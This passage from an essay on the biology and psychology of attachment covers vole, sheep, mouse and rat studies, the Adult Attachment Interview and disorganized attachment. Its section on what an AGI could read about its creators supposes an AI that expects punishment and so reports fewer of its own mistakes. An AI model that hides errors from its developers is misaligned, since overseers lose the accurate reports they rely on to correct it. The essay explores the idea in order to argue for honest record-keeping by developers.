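Berendzen and colleagues offered two explanations for why their results conflict with earlier work. The drugs used earlier may have acted on receptors other than the intended one, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way to bond. They looked for signs of such compensation and found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, though they checked vasopressin receptors in only a few animals. Oxytocin can also act through the V1a vasopressin receptor, so the two systems could be partly interchangeable. Unintended drug effects can't fully explain the conflict, because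 using a virus to reduce oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens also disrupted bonding in earlier research. Compensation during development fits that result better, since the virus changed animals that had developed normally. A decisive experiment would remove the receptor completely in adult voles.

A follow-up from the same group, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), tested how the mutants bond. The researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens while voles met, mated and chose between a partner and a stranger. They tested females after six hours with a male, about the earliest point at which normal females show a preference. Females without the receptor preferred their partners as clearly as normal females did, but they investigated unfamiliar males less at first meeting and later avoided them.

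Males take longer to bond, so they had five days. All ten normal males preferred their partners. Of the nine males without the receptor, five preferred their partners, three strongly preferred the stranger, and one fell in between. During their first half-hour with their partner, the males that later preferred strangers had spent more time in side-by-side contact and less time sniffing. Long and colleagues urge caution about this pattern because the groups were small.

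They conclude that oxytocin makes bonding faster and more reliable but is not strictly necessary for it. The results in males are consistent with the claim about reliability. The evidence for speed comes mainly from the drug studies and the group's earlier experiments, since the females in this study showed no delay at six hours. No single molecule accounts for the preference, and the older description of oxytocin as the chemical basis of attachment was too simple.

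### A ewe and her lamb

A mother that must pick out her own young can form a preference much faster than voles do. Sheep give birth in flocks, and a ewe that fed every lamb that approached would soon have too little milk for her own. Within roughly two hours of giving birth, a ewe learns her lamb's smell, and from then on she lets it suckle and butts other lambs away.

Barry Keverne, Keith Kendrick and other researchers traced the trigger for mothering in sheep to the birth. As the lamb passes through the birth canal, the pressure causes the ewe's brain to release oxytocin. Ewes that are not pregnant will start mothering a newborn if researchers give them the hormones of late pregnancy and then either stimulate the birth canal by hand or infuse oxytocin into the brain. Stimulating the birth canal can also lead a ewe that has already bonded with her own lamb to accept a strange one. If someone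 removes a lamb at birth and returns it many hours later, its mother may refuse it.

The ewe's bond with her lamb is a form of caregiving, separate from the lamb's tie to her. It is unusually informative because researchers can trigger it at will. The trigger makes the ewe ready to bond, and she then bonds with whichever newborn is present, normally her own.

### Contact as comfort

Recognising a particular individual would not alone make an infant want to be near her. In the late 1970s the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that this desire resembles opiate addiction. The brain produces its own opioids, chemicals that act like morphine. Panksepp suggested that company releases these opioids and that losing company lowers their levels, so that separation distress is a mild form of withdrawal. He and his colleagues had found that low doses of morphine reduced the cries of young animals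 separated from their mothers. *Opioidergic tuning of social attachment* sets out the current version of the idea, which researchers call the brain opioid theory of social attachment.

In Rome in 2004, Anna Moles, Francesca D'Amato and colleagues studied separation distress in mouse pups that lacked the mu-opioid receptor, morphine's main target. When the researchers took the pups from their mothers, the mutants made far fewer distress calls than normal pups. When the pups could return to their mother's nest, all the normal pups did, but only a third of the mutants did, according to a report by the Progress Educational Trust. HealthDay's *Study details possible cause of autism* reported that morphine calmed the normal pups and had no apparent effect on the mutants. The mutants reacted normally to other threats, so they were not simply placid or unable to call.

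The drop in calling is odd if separation distress is opioid withdrawal, because pups whose brains can't respond to their own opioids through the main receptor might be expected to feel deprived all the time and so call more. The usual interpretation is that the mutants got little pleasure from their mother and so lost little when she left. This interpretation supports the claim that opioids make contact rewarding more than the claim that withdrawal causes the distress.

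Like the voles without oxytocin receptors, these mice lacked a gene from conception, and their brains may have compensated. Gigliucci, Leonzino and colleagues found that such mice have extra oxytocin receptors in some brain regions (*Region Specific Up-Regulation of Oxytocin Receptors in the Opioid Oprm1−/− Mouse Model*, 2014). Researchers therefore can't attribute everything the pups did to missing opioid signals.

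Evidence that opioids affect attachment comes from other species as well as from the mutant mouse. Blocking mu-opioid receptors in part of the nucleus accumbens stopped prairie voles from forming a partner preference but left their mating unaffected. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* interprets this as "hedonic marking", in which the pleasure of mating makes one animal stand out from the others. If so, reward from contact helps create the preference as well as maintain it. *Variation at the mu-opioid receptor gene (OPRM1) influences attachment behavior* (Barr, Schwandt and colleagues, 2008) linked differences in attachment among infant rhesus monkeys to natural variation in the gene for the same receptor.

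Human evidence is thinner. *The jeong and haan of Vincent van Gogh*, a review of the chemistry of bonding and loss, describes experiments in which naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, weakened social feelings among women who were normally high in social affiliation. People with one variant of the receptor gene take more pleasure in company and also find rejection more painful, as one would expect if the same system affects both. However, opioids contribute to many pleasures and to pain relief, so blocking their receptors may dull feelings in general. The volunteers were also adults with established relationships, so their results can't show how a baby's first bond forms.

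### Being apart

Recent recordings suggest that some brain cells become active when company is missing, so separation distress may be more than the loss of something pleasant.

*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on adult female mice that had lived with their sisters. The researchers housed the mice alone for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its companion afterwards, and about an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. Anxiety and interest in objects did not rise, so isolation had not simply made the mice more active or nervous. The size of the rebound in social contact varied greatly between strains, which shows that genes affect how strongly an animal minds being alone.

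The researchers then recorded from the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, near cells that regulate thirst and sleep, and found two groups of neurons. One group became active during isolation and fell silent as soon as a companion returned, while the other was quiet in isolation and active at reunion. Switching on the isolation neurons with light made mice seek company even when they had not been alone, and longer stimulation had a stronger effect. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that activity in these neurons is unpleasant. Switching the neurons off reduced the rebound.

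This arrangement resembles Bowlby's control system, in that a signal builds up until contact switches it off. Liu and colleagues also found that mice need touch both to sense that others are present and to satisfy their need for company, which fits Harlow's results with the cloth mother. Contact looks like a need in its own right, like food and water, so there is no reason to expect the need to fade once feeding stops.

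However, these neurons do not form an attachment system. The mice were adults, and isolated ones preferred a group of three to a single companion, which is closer to loneliness than to missing a mother. A human infant with only this circuit would want company but might not prefer any particular person.

For infants, the closest evidence comes from Zelmanoff, Bornstein and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin signaling regulates maternally directed behavior during early life*. They separated 15-day-old mouse pups from their mothers for three hours, then reunited them and recorded the pups' ultrasonic calls. In some tests, they anaesthetised the mother to be sure that the calls came from the pup. Separated pups called much more at reunion than pups that had stayed with their mothers, especially when close to her. One type of call was most common before pups took a nipple, and another while they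 were attached to it.

The oxytocin neurons became more active when the mother was absent, and their activity rose just before each burst of calls and peaked as it began. It was lower again after the pups had spent 90 minutes back in the nest. A study of adult voles, *Reunion with a peer partner reduces PVN oxytocin neuron immunoreactivity*, found a similar drop when the animals rejoined a familiar companion. In these pups, oxytocin appears to be at least as much a part of calling for a missing mother as of the cuddling that popular accounts associate with it.

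Zelmanoff and colleagues tested whether oxytocin affects pups' behaviour in two ways. A drug that blocked oxytocin receptors during the separation changed the pups' calls, and the pups attached to the nipple less afterwards. Switching off the oxytocin neurons with light changed the calls but not the pups' other behaviour. The light method is more precise, so the evidence that oxytocin affects calling is stronger than the evidence that it affects how pups approach their mother. *A narrative review on oxytocin* also reports that mouse pups without any oxytocin called less when apart from their mothers.

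### Why the nasal sprays prove little

Studies in which people became more trusting or generous after sniffing an oxytocin spray are weak evidence about human bonds. *Effects of Oxytocin Receptor Agonism on Acquisition and Expression of Pair Bonding* (Ryabinin, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that oxytocin given from outside the body breaks down quickly, barely enters the brain, and acts on other receptors as well as its own. An effect of the spray may therefore come from vasopressin receptors or from oxytocin acting elsewhere in the body, and the lack of an effect may only mean that too little reached the brain.

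The level of oxytocin in the blood does not always reflect the activity of oxytocin neurons. In Zelmanoff and colleagues' pups, these neurons became more active during separation while the blood level stayed the same. The human results have also been hard to replicate. In the most famous study, published in 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that an oxytocin nasal spray made people hand over more money in a trust game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2020 and found no overall effect. Clinical trials of oxytocin for social difficulties in autism and other conditions have given mixed results. Even a reliable effect on trusting strangers would be weak evidence about a bond with one particular person.

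### When bonds form most easily

Ewes and newly hatched birds bond most readily during a short period of life. Something similar may be true of mammal infants, but the evidence is indirect. Oxytocin receptors in the brain are most numerous during infancy in mice and humans, which suggests that the young brain is especially responsive to the hormone. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* suggests that oxytocin may help organise the circuits for social behaviour as they develop, as well as operate them later.

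Early experience can have lasting effects. Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015), in *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, isolated prairie vole pups for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, the isolated females were less likely to form a partner preference, though those with more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens huddled more with their partners. The experiment didn't test isolation at later ages, so it can't show that later isolation would have done less harm. A period of easy bonding also has risks, since very young rat pups can bond to a source of pain.

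### What the circuits supply

Voles can bond without oxytocin receptors, so the same function can apparently run on different chemistry. This is a reason to describe these circuits by what they do, and anyone building such a system into an AGI would have to reproduce the functions rather than the hormones. The evidence points to five functions. All five are better established in animals than in human infants, and no experiment has shown all five working together in one species.

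| Function | What it does | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for the right kind of individual | Responds to simple inborn cues, such as soft contact, before the infant knows anyone | Infant monkeys cling to cloth whoever feeds them, and adult mice need touch to satisfy their need for company | Which cells do this in a human baby, and which cues matter most |
| Selective memory | Stores the cues of one individual and makes that individual preferable to others | Ewes learn their lamb's smell within hours, and prairie voles choose their partners over strangers | That a baby's preference for its mother uses the same mechanism as a bond between adult mates |
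| Comfort signal | Makes contact rewarding and calms distress | Morphine calms separated mouse pups, and pups without the mu-opioid receptor seek their mothers less | That a human baby's own opioids produce the relief it gets from being held |
| Distress signal | Makes absence unpleasant and prompts calling and searching | Isolation neurons in adult mice drive them to seek company, and oxytocin neurons in mouse pups affect their calls | That human infants have equivalent cells, and that the signal can depend on one missing person |
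| Sensitive period | Makes bonds form more easily at one stage of life | Ewes bond readily for a few hours after giving birth, and some birds soon after hatching | That the infant peak in oxytocin receptors marks such a period in humans, and when it closes |

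## What a child learns to expect: internal working models and their passage to the next generation

A baby may be born ready to attach to one particular person, but it still has to learn whether that person will come when it cries. Bowlby called what it learns an internal working model, a set of expectations about whether others will respond and whether it deserves a response. He took the idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in the 1940s that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. Such a model would explain why Ainsworth's secure babies were often calm when their mothers left the room at home.

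### How one expectation forms

Suppose a baby keeps bumping its head. Each time it cries, its mother may pick it up, tell it to stop, or fail to appear. The baby doesn't need to remember any single episode, only what usually happens next. According to *A perspective-based analysis of attachment*, a review covering pregnancy and the first two years, working models contain information about a specific caregiver, such as where she is and how available she is likely to be in given circumstances. A baby that expects comfort cries openly and soon stops. In the review's example, a baby that expects rejection may instead withdraw at hard times.

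A child's expectations also limit what it can find out, because it acts on them. Say a baby has cried for comfort 100 times and its mother has come 20 times. If the baby keeps an average, it expects her to come one time in five. Then the mother's life gets easier, and she starts coming nine times in ten. If the baby cries another 100 times, its average rises to 55 per cent. But a baby that expects little may cry only ten times in the same period, which raises its average to just 26 per cent. Real infants surely don't keep exact averages, and they may give recent events more weight. Still, anyone who asks for help less often will be slower to discover that it is now available.

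Expectations may also affect what a child pays attention to. Meinz et al. (2016) showed children social pictures alongside pictures of neutral objects. Children who had been more avoidant with their mothers as infants attended more to the objects, but only after a delay. The delay suggests they noticed the social pictures and then turned away from them.

When an event contradicts a child's expectation, the child may fit the event into the existing working model, perhaps by treating one kind response as a fluke. Psychologists call this assimilation. The child may instead change the model, which is called accommodation. Working models also become more automatic with use and can guide behaviour without the person's awareness. This saves effort but makes an outdated expectation harder to notice. Bowlby thought working models became harder to change after the first few years, though never fixed.

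A child that nobody answers might conclude that its mother is unreliable, or that it is not the sort of child people help. These conclusions are logically separate, but Bowlby thought they developed together in practice. The second conclusion is very hard to test for in a one-year-old. It is also unclear how a child who expects one thing of its mother and another of its father arrives at a general view of relationships.

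### Ovals on a slope

Babies cannot describe their expectations, but they tend to look longer at things that surprise them. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Johnson, Carol Dweck and Frances Chen used this tendency to study 21 infants aged 12 to 16 months, ten secure and eleven insecure in the Strange Situation. Each infant watched an animation of a large oval and a small one at the foot of a steep slope. The large oval, the "mother", moved halfway up and stopped. The small one began to pulse and bounce to the sound of a real baby crying. The researchers repeated the scene until the infant looked at it for only half as long as at first. They then showed two endings, one in which the mother came back down and one in which she continued up the slope.

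Secure infants looked at the mother who left for an average of 10.2 seconds and at the mother who returned for 7.3 seconds. For insecure infants the figures were 6.6 and 8.0 seconds. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and the insecure infants' slight preference for the return could easily have been chance. Seven of the ten secure infants looked longer at the mother who left, and seven of the eleven insecure infants looked longer at the mother who returned.

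Ovals were a good choice because the infants had no history with them, so any expectations must have come from elsewhere, plausibly from the care they had received. The Association for Psychological Science's *Infants Able to Distinguish Positive/Negative Parenting, Study Shows* quotes the researchers as calling the results "clear evidence" that infants' histories with their caregivers influence how they interpret the social world, a strong claim to base on 21 infants.

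Johnson and colleagues reported three more experiments of this type in *At the intersection of social and cognitive development* (2010). Secure infants expected the small figure to seek comfort and the large one to give it. Resistant infants also expected the small figure to seek comfort, but the large one to withhold it. Avoidant infants expected the small figure to stay away and the large one to offer no comfort. These expectations closely match the infants' own behaviour at reunion.

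Later work supports the link less clearly. In the eye-tracking study *Attachment and maternal sensitivity are related to infants' monitoring*, secure infants spent more of their time than insecure ones looking at the parent figure while it was apart from the baby figure, even after the researchers controlled for fearful temperament. But the two groups did not differ in how they watched the parent return or leave, where Johnson's groups had differed. One method records where infants look and the other how long they look, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate.

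If these differences reflected general optimism or pessimism about others, they should also appear in other scenes. *Variability in social reasoning* contrasts the caregiver animations with very similar ones about a ball struggling up a hill, in which infants' expectations seem to be much more alike. Infants' history of care apparently affects their expectations more when someone is distressed than when someone only needs a push. Even so, *The Cognitive Architecture of Infant Attachment* concludes that little is known about how infants build their working models.

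### Scoring how parents talk

Adults' descriptions of their childhoods may be wrong. The Adult Attachment Interview, developed in 1985 by Carol George, Nancy Kaplan and Mary Main, avoids this problem by scoring how coherently people talk about childhood, whether or not it was happy. *Adult Attachment Representations, Parental Responsiveness, and Infant Attachment* (van IJzendoorn, 1995) describes the procedure. The interviewer asks 15 questions in a fixed order. People choose five adjectives for their childhood relationship with each parent and explain each choice. They describe what they did when they were upset, hurt or ill, whether they ever felt rejected, and why they think their parents behaved as they did. The interviewer also asks about deaths and abuse.

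Coders then judge the transcript by four rules of good conversation: be truthful and have evidence, be brief but complete, be relevant, and be clear. One speaker might call her mother loving and later mention going outside whenever she hurt herself, because her mother would have been angry. If she doesn't notice the contradiction, the coder will probably classify her as dismissing. Preoccupied speakers are still angry or confused about their parents and get lost in long, tangled sentences. Unresolved speakers briefly lose track of their reasoning when they discuss a death or abuse. Secure (or autonomous) speakers give clear, consistent accounts and back them up, even if their childhoods were miserable.

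The interview has become a standard tool despite the work it takes. Bakermans-Kranenburg, Dagan and colleagues, in *Celebrating more than 26,000 adult attachment interviews*, estimate that the interviews reported so far would have taken one person 170 years. In their comparison group of North American mothers without psychiatric or other special risks, 53 per cent were secure, 22 per cent dismissing, 8 per cent preoccupied and 17 per cent unresolved.

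Coherence in the interview doesn't seem to simply reflect intelligence, a good memory or a talent for conversation. In most of the studies that van IJzendoorn reviewed, people's classifications were unrelated to their IQ or to their memory for events unconnected with attachment. When one team interviewed the same people about their jobs in a similar format, coherence on that subject didn't predict coherence about childhood. There also seems to be no simpler substitute for the interview. Main and colleagues wrote a questionnaire based closely on it, but gave it up after it failed to produce reliable results among students at Berkeley and Leiden. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues suggest one reason is that dismissing people tend to describe themselves too positively and preoccupied people too negatively.

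### Predicting the security of an unborn child

Main first compared parents' interviews with how their children had behaved years earlier, so the experience of raising a difficult child might have coloured a parent's answers. To rule this out, the psychologists Peter Fonagy, Howard Steele and Miriam Steele interviewed 100 women in London who were pregnant with their first child, and observed 96 of them with their babies in the Strange Situation a year after the birth. Mother and baby were both secure or both insecure in 75 per cent of cases. In a much later follow-up, *Maternal Adult Attachment Interview (AAI) Collected During Pregnancy Predicts Reflective Functioning*, the mothers' interviews also predicted how well 48 of the first-borns, at 16, could think about behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings.

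Van IJzendoorn pooled 18 samples with 854 parent-child pairs and found a correlation of 0.47 between a parent's security in the interview and the child's in the Strange Situation. Where he could compare the classifications directly, 75 per cent matched, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Studies that interviewed parents before the birth found a similarly strong link. He calculated that it would take another 1,087 studies with no effect to make the result statistically insignificant.

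Later estimates of the link are considerably smaller. Marije Verhage and colleagues, in *Narrowing the transmission gap* (2016), pooled 95 samples with 4,819 pairs and found a correlation of 0.31. Newer and unpublished studies showed smaller effects than older and published ones, so the early literature had probably overstated the link. Van IJzendoorn's figure of 1,087 studies did not rule this out, because it concerned only whether the link was zero, not how large it was. If we again assume that half of all parents and half of all children are secure, a correlation of 0.31 means that about two thirds of secure parents have secure children, compared with about a third of insecure parents. The group's next analysis, *Examining Ecological Constraints on the Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment* (2018), used individual records from 4,396 pairs and found a correlation of 0.29, with weaker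 transmission in families at risk.

### The transmission gap

A parent's way of talking about childhood cannot affect a baby directly. Attachment theorists assumed that the link was sensitivity, because a parent who doesn't need to shut out painful memories should find it easier to read a crying baby. Van IJzendoorn tested this assumption with a simple calculation. The interview correlated with parents' sensitivity at 0.34, and an earlier pooled analysis had put the correlation between sensitivity and infant security at 0.32. If sensitivity were the only route, the interview should correlate with infant security at about 0.34 × 0.32, or 0.11. The actual correlation was 0.47, and researchers call the unexplained 0.36 the transmission gap. Two years later, De Wolff and van IJzendoorn found a correlation of 0.24 between Ainsworth's own sensitivity scale and infant security, which would widen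 the gap to 0.39.

Some of the gap may come from measuring too narrow a range of parental behaviour. *Sensitivity, security and internal working models* (1999) proposed adding mind-mindedness, a parent's tendency to treat a baby as someone with thoughts and feelings. In *Taking Stock of Two Decades of Attachment Transmission Gap*, researchers visited 130 mothers and children four times and also rated support for autonomy, meaning how well a mother helps her child explore without taking over. Sensitivity and support for autonomy together fully accounted for the link between mothers' attachment and their children's. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single sample, and it fits the idea that a secure base matters as much as a safe haven. According to *Past attachment experiences, the potential link of mentalization*, however, sensitive care and parents' thinking about mental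 states can explain no more than 12 per cent of the variation in infant security.

Shared genes are a rival explanation, since the same inherited disposition might make a parent coherent and a baby easy to soothe. *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* (2022) reviews the mixed evidence. Early studies found close agreement between foster mothers and their unrelated infants, which shared genes cannot explain. Later studies contradicted this, and a pooled analysis found that the link depended on biological relatedness. In the largest twin study, heredity accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in security at age 15, far more than twin studies find in infancy.

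In 2023 Marco Del Giudice and John Haltigan proposed a more specific version, in which inherited intelligence makes parents coherent and children secure. Runze, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues tested it in *Intergenerational transmission of attachment*, using Dutch twins aged about nine or ten and their parents. Genetic scores for intelligence did not predict attachment in either generation, and the children's measured IQ predicted it in only one of two groups. But the genetic scores explain at most 7 per cent of the variation in measured intelligence, so this was a weak test. Runze and colleagues do not consider the proposal refuted.

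Stronger evidence that a parent's state of mind affects the child through the parent's behavior comes from Israeli kibbutzim. Van IJzendoorn reports that mothers' interviews predicted infant security in kibbutzim where babies slept at home, but the link was much weaker where babies slept in communal houses, away from their parents. A mother's state of mind can do little to help a baby at night if she isn't there to answer its cries.

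### Revising a model

The interview scores coherence, so adults who describe a harsh childhood coherently can still count as secure. Researchers call this "earned" security. Bowlby thought a trusted friend, spouse or therapist could make it possible by serving as a secure base for thinking over the past. Van IJzendoorn cites indirect support from the psychiatrist Michael Rutter and colleagues, who followed children raised in institutions and found that some became competent parents if they had a warm, supportive spouse in early adulthood.

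However, the interview relies on the speaker's own word that the childhood was bad. In 2002 Glenn Roisman and colleagues checked such cases against a Minnesota study that had observed the same people from infancy. Adults who appeared to have earned their security were no more likely than other secure adults to have been insecure as infants. People probably can revise their working models, as Bowlby believed, but a coherent account of an unhappy childhood is poor evidence that someone has done so.

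### Could anything refute it?

The ethologist Robert Hinde, who had helped Bowlby develop the theory, warned in 1988 that the working model could too easily explain anything. A concept that can be fitted to every outcome afterward predicts nothing. If an insecure child becomes an insecure adult, a researcher can say that the model persisted, and if not, that the child revised it. A researcher can also say that a crying baby expects help or has learned to exaggerate, and that a baby who doesn't cry feels safe or is hiding its distress.

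Defenders can reply that researchers have made predictions in advance that might have failed. Johnson and her colleagues predicted which ending would surprise secure infants before they measured looking times, and the London team predicted the behaviour of babies who were not yet born. The London result is more impressive but bears less directly on the concept, because it shows that something about the mother affects the baby, not that the baby has a model of her.

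Another reply is to replace the concept with a narrower one. Harriet Waters and Everett Waters proposed the secure base script, the expectation that someone in difficulty will signal, that help will come and will work, and that life will then go on. Runze and colleagues measured the script by giving people a title such as "Doctor's Office" and 12 prompt words, asking them to tell a story, and rating from 1 to 7 how fully the script appeared in it. The claim is testable because the script can be looked for in the stories people tell, but it doesn't capture much of how they feel about themselves. There is modest support for the narrow claim that children learn what to expect from a particular caregiver and act on it, while the broad claim that a single model formed in infancy guides relationships for life remains open to Hinde's objection.

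### What an AGI could read about its creators

Even the narrow claim matters for a brain-like AGI, which would presumably learn what to expect of people partly from how they responded when it needed something. A baby knows only how its parents have treated it and perhaps its siblings. An AGI that could read might also learn from papers, test reports, news stories and internal records how its developers had trained, tested and replaced earlier systems, whether they had made and kept promises to those systems, and what they did when a system admitted a fault.

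Suppose the developers tell the AGI that it can safely report its mistakes, but the records show that they shut down every earlier system that did so. A good predictor would give the records more weight, because past conduct is better evidence of what the developers will do next. Interview coders reason similarly when someone calls a parent loving but cannot recall a memory that supports the description. The AGI's expectations would therefore depend on its creators' conduct as well as their assurances.

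Reading might not affect an AGI in this way. A child draws few conclusions from how its parents treated the family car, and an AGI might likewise see earlier systems as irrelevant to its own prospects. Human working models are also mostly habits, and what dismissing adults say about a relationship can differ from what they have learned to expect of it. An AGI that had spent years with patient staff might expect patience by habit while knowing from the records that the same company had treated other systems badly. Nobody knows whether the habit or the knowledge would guide its behaviour when the stakes were high.

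Developers could keep unflattering records out of an AGI's training, but it would trust them only until it found out, and the discovery would be evidence that they concealed things. The record does not have to be spotless. Researchers have good reasons to put AI systems through staged tests, just as Ainsworth deliberately alarmed babies with a procedure in which the mother always came back. Developers could record why they ran such tests and what they did afterwards, so that a system reading the account later would find it consistent. The human evidence is thin, so it is a guess whether this could produce anything like earned security.

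A bad record would also be hard to overcome, for the same reason the quiet baby was slow to notice that its mother had improved. An AGI that expected punishment for reporting mistakes would report fewer of them, and so would have fewer chances to learn that the policy had changed. Unlike the baby, though, it could read about what happened to other systems that spoke up, and revise its expectations without taking the risk itself.

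## Bonds with frightening or abusive caregivers

Maltreated children often cling to the parent who hurts them and cry when separated from that parent, although experience ought to teach them to keep away. The young of several other species behave in much the same way. Children learn from experience what to expect of a caregiver, but bad experience does not seem to stop the bond from forming.

### Rat pups and the smell of a shock

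Researchers understand this best in rats. Newborn pups cannot see or hear for about two weeks, so they find their mother by smell. Her smell depends on her diet, so they have to learn it and relearn it when her diet changes. The neuroscientist Regina Sullivan and her colleagues train pups to like a new smell, such as peppermint, by presenting it with stroking, warmth or milk. The pups then approach the smell and will take a nipple in response to it.

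Pain can also lead rat pups to become attached to a smell. Bisaz and Sullivan (2012), in *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*, describe experiments in which pups received a tail pinch or a moderate electric shock along with an unfamiliar smell. Although the pups could feel the shocks, they later approached the smell and responded to it much as they did to their mother's.

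The explanation starts in the locus coeruleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that supplies noradrenaline to the olfactory bulb, which processes smell. Both pleasant and painful sensations activate these cells. In a young pup, one second of stroking or shock keeps them firing for 20 to 30 seconds, whereas in an adult the response lasts only milliseconds. If a smell is present while noradrenaline is being released into the bulb, the pup learns to approach that smell. In experiments, infusing noradrenaline into the bulb during a smell was enough to create this preference, and blocking noradrenaline receptors there prevented it.

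An adult rat would also link the smell to the shock through its amygdala, a region central to learning fear, and would then avoid the smell. According to *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment*, pain signals reach the young pup's amygdala too, but the pup learns no fear from them. Fear learning needs corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone. A young pup has little of it and produces hardly any more when shocked.

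This sensitive period ends at about ten days. The locus coeruleus starts to shut itself off quickly, stress begins to raise corticosterone, and a shock now teaches the pup to avoid the smell that came with it. For roughly the next five days, though, the result depends on whether the mother is present. *Maternal presence serves as a switch between learning fear and attraction* (Moriceau and Sullivan, 2006) found that pups trained alone avoided the smell, while pups trained with their mother were attracted to it. Her presence lowered their corticosterone. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* reports that when researchers restored the hormone, the pups learned to avoid the smell even with her there. This is good evidence that corticosterone controls which response the pups learn.

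Bisaz and Sullivan suggest that the arrangement evolved because a mother rat occasionally handles her pups roughly or treads on them, for instance when she enters or leaves the nest. A pup that learned to avoid her would lose its food and warmth, so approaching a rough mother is safer. This is plausible, but the experiments tested how the learning works, not why it evolved. The pups' learning is also much simpler than human attachment, since an artificial smell can stand in for the mother.

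Tottenham, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar switch in preschoolers in *Parental presence switches avoidance to attraction learning in children*. According to Science News' *Parents’ presence promotes a child’s pluck*, which covered an early presentation of the work, children aged three to five saw a green triangle and a blue square, and a noise like fingernails on a chalkboard accompanied only the square. Some sat with a parent and others with a researcher. Later, without their parents, they chose between two doors marked with the shapes to get a present. Those who had sat with the researcher avoided the square, whereas those who had sat with a parent preferred it. This suggests that a parent's presence can make a child approach something unpleasant that it would otherwise avoid, but the experiment does not show children bonding with someone who hurts them, because the parents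 had not caused the noise.

### Monkeys with violent mothers

Harlow's laboratory found that infant rhesus monkeys returned to mothers that hurt them. In the 1960s it mated females that had grown up without mothers. Some of them ignored their infants or attacked them, hitting them, biting them or pushing their faces into the floor, but the infants kept trying to climb back on. Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi later tried to make infants depressed by giving them cloth mothers that shook violently, blew out compressed air or pushed out blunt brass spikes. The infants held on harder, or waited until the spikes went back in and then returned.

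These accounts describe small numbers of animals, and Harlow liked a dramatic story, but the behavior is what Bowlby's theory predicts. Being hit alarms an infant, and alarm activates the attachment system, so an infant hit by its mother seeks her out.

### Fright without solution

In 1990 Mary Main and the psychologist Erik Hesse used the same reasoning to explain a group of human babies who did not fit Ainsworth's three patterns. A baby frightened by its caregiver has reasons to approach and to flee the same person at once, and neither ends its fear. Main and Hesse called this "fright without solution". Main and Judith Solomon had already sorted these babies' odd behaviour in the Strange Situation under seven headings. *Disorganized attachment in infancy*, a consensus statement by Granqvist, Sroufe and colleagues (2017), lists them.

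| Heading | What a coder might see |
|---|---|
| Contradictory behaviour in sequence | The baby greets its mother warmly, then abruptly turns away and goes blank |
| Contradictory behaviour at the same time | It approaches her with its head turned away |
| Undirected, misdirected or interrupted movement | It cries for her, then moves away from her when she comes in |
| Repetitive, lopsided or mistimed movement and strange postures | It rocks, or only one side of its face moves |
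| Freezing, stilling or slowed movement | It stops for many seconds with its arms in the air |
| Fear of the parent | It jerks back with a frightened face as she approaches |
| Disorientation | It wanders about, or raises its arms to the stranger when its mother returns |

Many babies do one of these things briefly, so coders classify a baby as disorganized only if the behaviour is intense enough to disrupt its attempts to get comfort. Duschinsky traces the category to Main's interest in the limits of avoidance, particularly how long an alarmed baby can keep appearing not to need its mother.

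Parents can frighten a baby without being violent. Observers have linked disorganized attachment to parents who loom into the baby's face, speak in a haunted voice, adopt an animal-like attack posture, or seem to slip into a trance. Granqvist and colleagues say that such behaviour is especially common among parents still troubled by a death or by abuse in their own past, whom the Adult Attachment Interview classifies as unresolved. In one study, most of the babies whose mothers were unresolved about an earlier stillbirth were disorganized, though nobody supposed that these mothers were abusive.

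Solomon and Carol George proposed that a parent could have a similar effect by repeatedly failing to respond. If nothing ever switches off a baby's attachment system, the baby may stay so alarmed that any strategy for getting comfort breaks down. The baby's biology probably contributes too, since some studies have found that certain gene variants raise the risk of disorganization when care is poor. But a baby's disorganization with one parent does not predict disorganization with the other, so the cause must lie mostly in the particular relationship.

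### How many maltreated children are disorganized

If fear of the caregiver causes disorganization, maltreated children should be disorganized much more often. *Attachment security and disorganization in maltreating and high-risk families* (Cyr, Euser and colleagues, 2010) pooled the available studies and compared them with low-risk families, where about 15 per cent of children are disorganized. Seven samples with 392 maltreated children differed from this norm by 2.19 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Rates ranged from 32 per cent, among severely neglected and underweight infants, to 90 per cent in the largest sample, and averaged about 60 per cent when weighted by sample size. A smaller pooled analysis in 1999 found 48 per cent.

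Children from disadvantaged families with no known maltreatment differed from the norm by only 0.48 standard deviations. Cyr and colleagues counted how many of six risks applied to most families in each sample: low income, low education, a single parent, a teenage mother, drug or alcohol abuse, and belonging to an ethnic minority. Samples with up to four of these risks did not differ reliably from the norm. Samples with five risks differed by 1.20 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from the figure for maltreated children.

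Cyr and colleagues conclude that accumulated disadvantage is about as harmful as maltreatment in this respect. I think this overstates the result. The gap between 1.20 and 2.19 is almost a full standard deviation, and a comparison of eight samples with seven could easily miss a real difference. Cyr and colleagues also acknowledge that some maltreatment in the disadvantaged families may have gone undetected. The finding still matters because it means disorganized attachment can be fairly common in families where nobody has harmed the child.

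Social workers in several countries have nevertheless used signs of disorganization as evidence of abuse. Granqvist and more than forty co-authors, including Main, Hesse and Solomon, wrote their statement partly to stop this. To see why, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 babies are maltreated and that half of these are disorganized, along with 15 per cent of the other 950. A coder who made no mistakes would find about 168 disorganized babies, of whom only 25 had been maltreated. The test would also miss the other 25 maltreated babies.

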